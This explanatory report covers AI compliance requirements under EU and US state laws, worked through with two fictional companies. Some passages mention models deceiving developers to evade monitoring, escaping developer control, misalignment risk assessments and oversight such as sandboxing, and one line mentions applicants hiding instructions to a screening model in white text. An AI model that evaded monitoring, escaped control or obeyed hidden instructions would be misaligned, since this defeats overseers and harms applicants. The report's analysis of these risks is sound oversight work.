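# Audit Logging, Risk Assessment and Third-Party Audits as Compliance Requirements for Generative AI

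## The three requirements and the rules that impose them

A generative AI system combines a trained model, which produces text, images, code or actions, with the instructions, filters, tools and monitoring around it. Since 2023 China, the European Union and several American states have adopted rules for the organisations that build and use these systems, and three requirements recur. An organisation must keep logs, which are time-stamped records of events in the system, made automatically. It must carry out a risk assessment, which means identifying possible harms, estimating their likelihood and severity, and deciding whether the risk that remains after precautions is acceptable. In a few places it must also undergo a third-party audit, in which an independent party compares evidence, some of it non-public, with stated requirements and gives a conclusion.

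A company that trains a very large model shares almost no legal duties with a company that uses the same model to screen job applicants. Of the three American states with laws on the most capable models, only Illinois requires anyone to hire an outside auditor.

### From obligation to verdict

Compliance begins with an obligation, something that a law, standard or contract requires an organisation to do. Obligations tend to be worded generally, so somebody has to turn each one into a criterion, a requirement precise enough to check evidence against. The organisation then gathers the evidence, and an examiner (its own compliance staff, a regulator or an auditor) decides whether it meets the criterion.

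Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to summarise job applications. Under the EU's AI Act, such a system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Nobody can check this requirement as written, because it doesn't specify which events count. So a compliance officer writes a criterion that every summary must leave a record with the time, the model version and the application number. An examiner draws sixty applications from March and finds records for fifty-seven. The other three date from an afternoon when the logging service was down. Whether the company complied depends on whether its criterion allowed for outages. If the officer never considered them, the company will have to settle that question with a regulator.

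Much of the difficulty in AI compliance lies in turning obligations into criteria. Accountants settled most of the criteria for company accounts decades ago. Europe's standards bodies are late in producing criteria for AI, and the American states leave developers to write many of their own.

Logs, risk assessments and audits also depend on one another. Say the company's risk assessment finds that the assistant's summaries tend to leave out degrees from foreign universities. The company adds a control (a measure to prevent, detect or correct a failure) that requires recruiters to open the original application before rejecting anybody. The control only works if recruiters follow it, and with thousands of applications, the practical way to check is a log of who opened which file and when. Without that log, an auditor who arrives a year later can read the policy and ask recruiters what they believe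 they do, but can't reliably check whether they opened the applications.

Engineers need the risk assessment to know what to log, and a company that skips it will probably log whatever is easiest to log. The auditor takes some of the criteria from the assessment and much of the evidence from the logs. The company also needs the logs to check whether it correctly estimated the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

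If a company skips the audit, outsiders have only its word to rely on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more would not fully solve this, because many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have some stake in the conclusion. Their point about confidentiality still seems right, because a full description of how a developer stops its model from helping with a biological weapon would also help people trying to get around those safeguards.

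### Evaluation, verification, certification and audit

Press releases use these words almost interchangeably, and a reader who confuses them can overestimate how much anyone checked. Brundage and colleagues offer usable definitions for most of them.

An evaluation, in the everyday sense, is a test that measures what a model or system can do or tends to do. For example, a laboratory might ask a model five hundred questions about handling pathogens and score the answers. Somebody still has to decide what score would be too high.

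Verification means confirming that a claim is true. For example, a developer states how much computing power it used in training, and someone with access to the records checks the figure. Even a verified claim may not show whether the model is safe.

An audit is broader than an evaluation or a verification of claims. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Assurance means justified confidence, and how much an audit provides depends on the auditor's access, effort and independence. An auditor may run evaluations and verify claims, but also works from stated criteria and concludes whether they are met.

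Certification adds a formal attestation, a certificate that a certification body issues after finding that a product or management system meets a published standard. The certificate covers only what the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, concerns how an organisation runs its AI work, including who is responsible, how it assesses risk and how it corrects mistakes. A company can therefore release a bad model while holding that certificate, because the standard applies to its management system.

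EU law has its own term, "conformity assessment", which the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements. The definition does not require an outside assessor. Sometimes an independent "notified body" does the assessment and sometimes the company does it alone, so a system can pass without anyone outside the company having examined it.

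### Two fictional organisations

Larkfield is a fictional developer in California. A developer is an organisation that trains a model or places an AI system on the market; EU law calls it the provider. Larkfield's current model took 3 × 10^26 computing operations to train, above the 10^26 threshold that American states use to define a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. Larkfield had revenue of $2 billion last year. It released the model in March 2026 and sells access to it in the United States and the EU. Its engineers use a stronger, unreleased version to write code.

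Penhallow, also fictional, is a freight company in Rotterdam with 2,000 employees. It trains no models, but it has built an assistant that sends each job application and the job description to Larkfield's model and returns a half-page summary of how the applicant matches the listed requirements. A recruiter reads the summary and decides whom to interview. All the jobs are in the EU.

Each company's duties depend on what it makes (a model, or a system built on one), what role the law gives it, where people use the product, and how large the company is. Penhallow is both the deployer and the provider of its assistant, so it has both sets of duties. It is a deployer because it uses an AI system in its own work. It is also a provider because it built the assistant. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's text, providers include anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under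 their own name, and "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. Penhallow is likely to miss its role as provider because it thinks of itself as Larkfield's customer. If it had bought a finished screening product from a vendor, the vendor would have had the provider's duties.

Being based in California does not exempt Larkfield from the Act, which covers providers that place systems or general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they have their offices. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people use their system's output in the EU.

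### The EU AI Act

The Act regulates systems by their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities, under two nearly separate sets of rules. Penhallow falls under the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. Penhallow probably doesn't qualify for the exemption in Article 6 for systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and a text that matches an applicant against a list of requirements looks a lot like profiling.

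As the provider of a high-risk system, Penhallow has to run a risk management process throughout the system's life, build in automatic logging, write technical documentation and arrange human oversight. It also has to complete a conformity assessment before putting the assistant into service. For employment systems, the provider does this by internal control, without a notified body. As a deployer, Penhallow must also follow the instructions for use, assign people to oversee the assistant and keep its logs. None of these duties requires an independent auditor. The legislators reserved outside assessment mainly for certain biometric systems and for products that already needed it under safety law, such as medical devices.

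These duties have not started yet. They would have applied from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, but the EU postponed them by an amending law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The amended *Article 113* contains two new dates:

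- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, under the Act's Annex III. Recruitment is in this group.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I, for example as a safety component of a machine.

Under Article 111, the rules don't apply to a system already in service when they take effect unless its design later changes significantly. This exemption probably makes little difference for an assistant whose underlying model changes every few months.

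The delay stems from a lack of agreed criteria. A high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the Commission requested and then listed in the Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. That is about as much certainty as a company can get. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and were still developing the rest. Penhallow therefore has a year left to prepare for requirements that mostly have no agreed technical meaning yet. It can and should start on the logging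 and the risk assessment now, but it may have to redo parts of both.

Larkfield's duties come from the chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since 2 August 2025. The provider of any such model must write technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Penhallow relies on the second duty because it cannot assess its assistant's risks without knowing something about the underlying model.

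The Act imposes heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and Larkfield's model exceeds the Act's threshold thirty times over. Larkfield must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Unlike the rules for high-risk systems, the chapter does not require automatic logging.

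Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaches of most high-risk duties. For Larkfield, which has an annual turnover of $2 billion, the maximum is $60 million.

#### What the Code of Practice is worth

Larkfield can try to meet these duties through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter expands the Act's short phrases about systemic risk into something like criteria, including what a risk assessment should contain.

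Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but signing it does not create a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's researchers state that only harmonised standards can do that, although the Commission presents the Code as a comparable compliance tool. Signing still spares providers a good deal of explanation, because those that don't sign must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, so the Code will be the main benchmark for some time.

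The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds Meta, because signing the Code is only one way for a company to show that it complies.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have laws on frontier models. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the House passed it by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

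Larkfield's lawyers should read the statutes, because summaries do not always match them. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say New York's law covers only models with more than $100 million in computing costs and harm to 100 people. Both figures come from the 2025 version, which the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals. The amended text has no cost test and replaces the figure of 100 people with 50. The comparison below uses that text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the copy of the California statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws.

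| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations, fine-tuning included | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, affiliates included | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
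| Published frontier AI framework (large developers) | Yes, with yearly review | Yes, with yearly review | Yes, with yearly review, from 2028 |
| Transparency report at release | Yes; large developers add risk-assessment summaries | Same | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form |
| Summaries to the state of risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same | Same |
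| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Statement of owners and contacts (large developers) | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in this law | Yes |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
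| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, since frontier developers operate in all three states anyway. The definitions clearly support the second view. Whole paragraphs are identical, including the list of three kinds of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; and the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The laws differ on audits, filings and how quickly incidents must be reported. A developer that complies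 with the Illinois law will meet most of the requirements of the other two.

The central duty is to publish a frontier AI framework, which is the developer's policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. All three statutes list ten subjects that it must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased models and the use of third parties to assess risk. None of them sets the thresholds, so Larkfield chooses its own and can be fined if it breaks its own framework. This gives a developer a reason to make few promises and word them vaguely. The statutes partly counter this by making the framework public, requiring the developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, and treating materially false statements about compliance as violations. New York also requires the framework to explain matters "in detail",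 a phrase the other two statutes lack. Even so, a developer is judged mostly against standards it wrote itself, so the judgment can only be as demanding as those standards.

None of the three laws requires Larkfield to record what its models do, but it needs such records to meet its duties. For example, one of the four kinds of critical safety incident is a model deceiving Larkfield to get around its monitoring. Larkfield cannot report that within 72 hours without some record of what the model did.

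The mandatory audit in Illinois examines compliance only with "this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal-use risk and the ban on false statements. It does not cover incident reporting, which is in Section 15, or whistleblower protection, which is in Section 20. Summaries of the Act suggest a broader audit; Levi and colleagues, for example, describe one of compliance with the Act's obligations. Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also included an audit, but negotiators dropped it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

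In Illinois, only the framework and the audit wait until 2028. The statute's other duties begin on 1 January 2027. These include the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules, which Davis Wright Tremaine mentions, but also transparency reports and incident reports. For a year, a large developer must therefore summarise the assessments it made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require it to have. Larkfield already has a framework for California, so this will barely affect it. In New York the whole law begins on 1 January 2027, as the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) confirms.

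The civil penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers, but smaller ones also have reporting duties. For example, a start-up that used investors' money to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and has revenue of only $100 million, is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must provide a basic transparency report and incident reports in all three states, but does not face those penalties if it fails to do so.

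Penhallow has no obligations under any of these laws, even if it fine-tunes Larkfield's model. In California and New York, whether a person is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power that person used or intends to use. Fine-tuning a frontier model therefore does not by itself make a company a frontier developer, even though the operations that count towards 10^26 include those of the original training run. The Illinois definition is looser but suggests the same result. The harm that Penhallow could do is also far from what the statutes define as a catastrophic risk, even if its assistant did many people a serious injustice by wrongly passing over every applicant with a foreign degree.

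Federal law could displace much of this. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Levi and colleagues point out that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. Even without pre-emption, California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own. Illinois would accept a federal regime in place of its entire Act, but only if that regime includes independent audits at least as strict as its own.

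### Pledges, filings and voluntary standards

The federal government has so far worked through promises. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its four commitments concerned an internal safety team, an external auditor, technical safety controls, and review by an independent committee of the board. They had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced a schedule. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

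- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for the technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

All of this is voluntary. Stan also observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire a firm on 30 December, fully keep its promise, and see no audit report for years. The accord is at least fast, bringing auditors into six companies a year before Illinois would. It remains unclear what the auditors will compare the companies with, because each company sets its own minimum standards, and these are due a month after the hiring.

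In China, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion need permission before they open the service to the public. To get it, they must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

Nearly every compliance department uses two voluntary documents, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST and ISO/IEC 42001. The NIST framework, which has a companion profile for generative AI, offers a method for finding and managing risks but no criteria for passing, while ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that a certification body can audit. Neither is binding by itself, but both have indirect legal effect because all three state statutes require a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework.

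### Which duties bind each organisation

Larkfield has not signed the accord and offers no service in China, so its binding duties come from the EU and the three states. Penhallow's binding duties come only from the EU.

| | Larkfield (trains the model) | Penhallow (builds and uses the assistant) |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | No express duty to log automatically, though incident reports and audits presuppose records | EU: automatic logging and log-keeping, from 2 December 2027 |
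| Risk assessment | EU: evaluation and systemic-risk duties, since the model's release in March 2026. Framework and assessment summaries: California, already in force; New York, from 1 January 2027; Illinois, summaries from 1 January 2027 and framework from 1 January 2028 | EU: risk management over the system's whole life, from 2 December 2027 |
| Outside check | Illinois: independent audit every year, from 1 January 2028 | None under the AI Act; Penhallow carries out its own conformity assessment |
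| Largest fine | EU: about $60 million. States: $1 million to $3 million per violation | EU: €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

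## Assessing risk before release

Larkfield and Penhallow assess very different risks, but both follow the same sequence of steps. Before testing, each company defines its system and the uses it expects, lists the ways the system could harm people, and decides how much risk it will accept. It then uses the test results to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, works out how far its controls reduce the harm, and compares the residual risk with the limit it set. Finally, it records who decided to release the system and why.

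The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed official version of this procedure. A provider that signs the chapter identifies its model's systemic risks, analyses each one and determines whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this cycle before it puts the model on the EU market. During development it can run lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time.

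### From system to scenario

A model's risk depends on how it is deployed. The same model can do more damage with web access than without, and more still if a user can pay for hours of computation on one question. Larkfield should therefore record which versions it will sell, which tools they can use and who will have access to each version. The Code also requires it to describe the versions it uses itself, including the unreleased one that writes code for its engineers.

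Penhallow's description is shorter, but it should cover likely use as well as intended use. On a busy day, recruiters are likely to reject people after reading only the summary.

Every signatory of the Code must assess four risks. *Safety Security Framework*, a public-domain compliance template, lists them as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. They can draw on incident databases, research literature and expert interviews, and must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

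For each risk, the provider then writes specific scenarios, because a category like "biological weapons" is too broad to test. A usable scenario specifies a person (say, someone with an undergraduate degree in biology), what that person already has, which step they currently can't complete, and how the model might help them complete it. An evaluator then knows whom to recruit for an experiment and what to measure.

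For more ordinary harms, many companies start from NIST's profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues). The final version, known as AI 600-1, was published in July 2024. It covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. Two of the risks closely fit Penhallow's case. "Confabulation" is NIST's word for false content that a model states with confidence, and "human-AI configuration" includes people's tendency to trust automated output too much. Neither the profile nor the framework it accompanies sets pass marks.

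NIST wrote the profile under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the profile remains. In a February 2026 note added to *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI* (Werner, 2024), the audit firm BABL AI still called the final version the authoritative guidance. The profile predates most of the AI agents that companies now use, so it works better as a first checklist than as a complete one.

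### Setting the limit before the test

Under the Code, a provider expresses its limits mainly as risk tiers, which are measurable levels of a model's capability. It must define at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The provider explains why the risk is acceptable below a given tier, describes the safeguards it would need above that tier, and estimates when one of its models will reach it. It includes all of this in its framework, which it must finalise at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

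The provider also has to leave a safety margin. Suppose Larkfield gives novices a harmless laboratory-planning task that stands in for a dangerous one. Without the model, 10 percent complete it. Larkfield sets the start of its next tier at 40 percent completing it with the model's help, but will act at 30 percent. It leaves this ten-point margin because its testers may not have found everything the model can do, later improvements may make the model more capable, and users may find ways around the safeguards.

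The result is 33 percent, which is below the tier's threshold but above the lower limit Larkfield set for itself, so the model needs stronger safeguards before release. If the team had seen the result before setting the margin, someone could have argued reasonably for a margin of five points, and Larkfield would have released the model as it was.

Margins are hard to measure in practice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once promised to test its models with a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

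Under the Code, Larkfield chooses its own tiers and margins. It has to justify them to the AI Office, which at least gets an unredacted copy of the framework.

### Estimating what remains

A provider estimates the probability and severity of a harm by combining its test results with a model of how the harm would occur. Under the Code, it can express this estimate in formats ranging from a one-word score such as "moderate" to a probability range with an amount of damage in euros. Most developers use words rather than numbers for the most serious risks.

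The provider also compares the risk the model poses with safeguards in place to the risk it poses at full capability. This shows how much of the model's safety depends on the safeguards. If Larkfield's model would be dangerous without its filters, the filters deserve at least as much testing as the model.

A signatory may proceed only if it determines that the residual risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment, starting with identifying risks. Repeating that step makes sense because safeguards can themselves cause harm. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens will also block some questions from doctors.

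The Code offers a model structure for who decides. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks that their work creates. An executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors how they manage those risks. A board committee oversees both, and an internal audit function reports to the board on whether the arrangement works. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set out a similar structure in April 2025, in which an internal advisory group made recommendations, the leadership accepted or rejected them, and a board committee provided oversight. In either structure, a useful record shows the recommendation and the decision separately, with names and dates, so that a reader can see when the leadership overruled the specialists.

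### The Model Report

A signatory sends the results to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. It must contain:

- **The model.** How the provider built it, what it can do, how people use it, how its versions differ, and how the provider intends it to behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request).
- **The reasons for proceeding.** A detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins; the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold; and an account of how the provider made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.
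- **The evidence.** The risk estimates and all relevant evaluation results, with an explanation of how the provider ran and scored each test, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each.
- **The safeguards.** What they are, why they are sufficient, where they fall short, and which attackers the security measures should withstand.
- **Outside views.** Any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no outside evaluator took part.
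- **What is changing.** How the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months, and anything about it that changes the wider risk landscape.

The random samples are a good idea because reading five transcripts will often reveal that the model misunderstood a test or that a grader accepted nonsense, which a table of scores may not show. Stating the conditions under which the justification would fail may matter even more, because it commits the provider in advance to what evidence would change its mind.

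The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. The provider must submit it by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it submits an interim version and the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith. Larkfield could therefore sell a model for weeks before an official found a flaw in the report's reasoning. The public sees at most a summary, which the Code requires only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

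Larkfield doesn't need a separate assessment for California. In May 2026 OpenAI published a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that covers both the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in the EU's.

### Article 9 and the screening assistant

Article 9 of the AI Act sets out Penhallow's risk management duties. The sequence resembles the Code's, but it covers harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Article 9 also ranks the remedies, so the provider first tries to remove or reduce a risk through design, then adds controls for what it can't remove, and then informs and trains the people who use the system. Penhallow therefore can't just warn recruiters about a risk that it could fix in the assistant.

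Article 9 is stricter than the Code in one respect. The provider must test the system before putting it into service, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand. Each residual risk, and the overall residual risk, must then be acceptable. Article 9 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and the European standard that might have helped is not finished. Penhallow does not send a report to anyone, but keeps the assessment in its technical documentation, where an authority may ask to see it.

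Suppose, to keep the numbers round, that the assistant writes 200,000 summaries a month, far more than a freight company with 2,000 employees would need. If one summary in 1,000 contains an invented fact that would disqualify the applicant, such as a driving ban, the assistant produces 200 of these errors a month. As a control, Penhallow requires recruiters to open the original application before rejecting anyone. To test this control, the company plants 200 errors in a set of summaries, and the recruiters miss 10, or 5 percent.

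200,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 10

On these figures, Penhallow wrongly turns away about ten applicants a month.

Ten misses are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true miss rates that fit the result, runs from about 2.4 to 9 percent by the exact binomial method, or between 5 and 18 applicants a month. The range of applicants is still too narrow, because it treats the error rate of 1 in 1,000 as exact. If the assistant invents a disqualifying fact in 1 summary out of 500, the monthly figures double.

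Whether Penhallow can release the assistant depends on the limit it set beforehand:

| Most applicants Penhallow will accept harming in a month | If it compares the limit with the best estimate (10) | If it compares the limit with the upper end of the range (18) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Release | Release |
| 12 | Release | Hold back |
| 4 | Hold back | Hold back |

With a limit of 12, whether the system passes depends on whether the company applies the limit to the best estimate or the upper end of the range, so it should also write down that choice before the test. Using the upper end is a simple way to build in a safety margin. It also gives the company a reason to pay for a larger test, since more planted errors would narrow the range.

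The unit also affects how the result looks. Ten applicants a month is 0.005 percent of summaries, or 120 people a year. A manager who wants to release the assistant will probably quote the percentage. Neither figure shows who these people are. If most of them have foreign degrees, Penhallow may have a discrimination problem even at a rate it would otherwise accept, so it needs a separate limit on disparities between groups.

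Suppose Penhallow had chosen 12 and the upper end, and so has to delay the assistant's release. Its engineers add a check that blocks any disqualifying statement without a matching passage in the application. If the check catches 80 percent of the invented facts, 40 bad summaries a month remain. At the old miss rate, those would harm 2 applicants, with a range of about 1 to 4. But the errors that the check misses may also be the ones that recruiters find hardest to spot, so Penhallow has to repeat the planted-error test with errors of that kind before it can rely on the new figure.

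### Risk Reports and safety cases

Larkfield can't assess its worst risks with a single calculation, so it needs a written argument. Two leading developers have recently published their methods for making one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still in force in early December. For each way its models might contribute to a catastrophe, Anthropic presents the evidence on what the models can do and how they behave, describes its safeguards, and assesses the remaining risk. It then explains whether the benefits justify that risk, which the Code's Model Report doesn't include. It must also report where its practice departed from what it described last time.

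Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. This analysis is the closest it comes to an assessment before release, as a Risk Report does not accompany each release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve the Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight powers, normally see the report only after it is approved. They must also approve it when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway.

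Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument. One chapter covers misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developer would reject. The chapter rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company splits the risk into types of misalignment and considers, for each, the probability that it exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that the safeguards would not stop. Penhallow multiplied the same kinds of quantity using counts, whereas Anthropic mostly has verbal estimates such as "unlikely". Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents,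 according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

OpenAI has chosen the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk already used in other safety-critical industries. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability.

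By November OpenAI had connected safety cases to a staged process, described in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research it keeps a model in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the model can reach. When staff begin to use the model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. When customers get access, the company adds protection against misuse at scale. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. Reviewing a model at each stage seems better than assessing it once before sale, because a capable model can cause damage during training or while only its developer's engineers are using it. Larkfield has been using its strongest version internally without releasing it.

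### How assessments go wrong

Companies are tempted to move a threshold once they have seen the results. Penhallow's upper estimate was 18 and its limit was 12, so its managers could decide that the limit had always been too cautious. The practice is hard to police because they might be right.

Between its February and August reports, Anthropic reworded its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological weapons, and said it had revised the biological one to track the threat more closely. Mowshowitz finds the new research wording harder to parse but acceptable. He worries that the biological threshold now covers only one route to a weapon, in which the model substitutes for scarce human experts. He expects that if any leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other reason to ignore it. He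 accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changes made while a release is pending.

The largest change to the policy came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Earlier versions had included that promise (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could end up setting the pace. It kept the freedom to pause, and in November 2026 it stopped the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

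The Code requires a version number and a changelog for every revision of a framework, which makes changes visible but doesn't prevent them. A stricter rule would be easy to write. It would apply a new threshold only to the next model and require the company to judge the current model by the old threshold.

Missing scenarios are harder to detect, because nothing in the document points to them. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and one of its eight claims is that this threat modelling is sufficient. Mowshowitz disagrees, because the scenarios cover models that do harm on purpose and exclude honest mistakes and careless code, whereas he reads recent incidents at OpenAI as mostly incidental harm. He adds that preparing for eight listed dangers teaches a company little about a ninth, because it designed its defences with those eight in mind. Anthropic's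 narrow focus is partly deliberate, since the policy covers only catastrophic risks and the company deals with other harms elsewhere, but this doesn't address catastrophes that begin as accidents.

Penhallow's list could have similar gaps. Its calculation covers invented facts but not omitted ones, such as the missing foreign degrees. It also doesn't cover applicants who hide instructions to the model in white text on a white page. To find such cases, the company would do well to ask people who didn't build the assistant, including some who have applied for jobs through it.

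A third failure is to count a control without checking that it works. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers were not running on 133 million conversations with the company's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had wrongly assumed that they ran everywhere. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that the company did not notice the gap for eleven months and then revised its earlier assessment of the bioweapon risk for the worse.

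Such an error would invalidate Penhallow's calculation. In the planted-error test, recruiters opened every application, as the rule requires. If the logs later show that in ordinary work they open only 70 percent of applications before rejecting them, and they miss every error in the rest, the real miss rate is 0.7 × 5 percent plus 30 percent, or 33.5 percent. The number of applicants harmed each month then rises from 10 to 67, even though the assumptions about the model are unchanged.

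### Severe risks without frequencies

Larkfield cannot measure the risk of a pandemic by staging 200 attempts and counting how many its filters miss. The gravest scenarios have no record of past events from which to calculate a rate, and by the time such a record existed, it would be too late to use it. Test scores also help less than they used to. Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research have saturated, meaning its models score so high that the results no longer separate a safe level from a dangerous one. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

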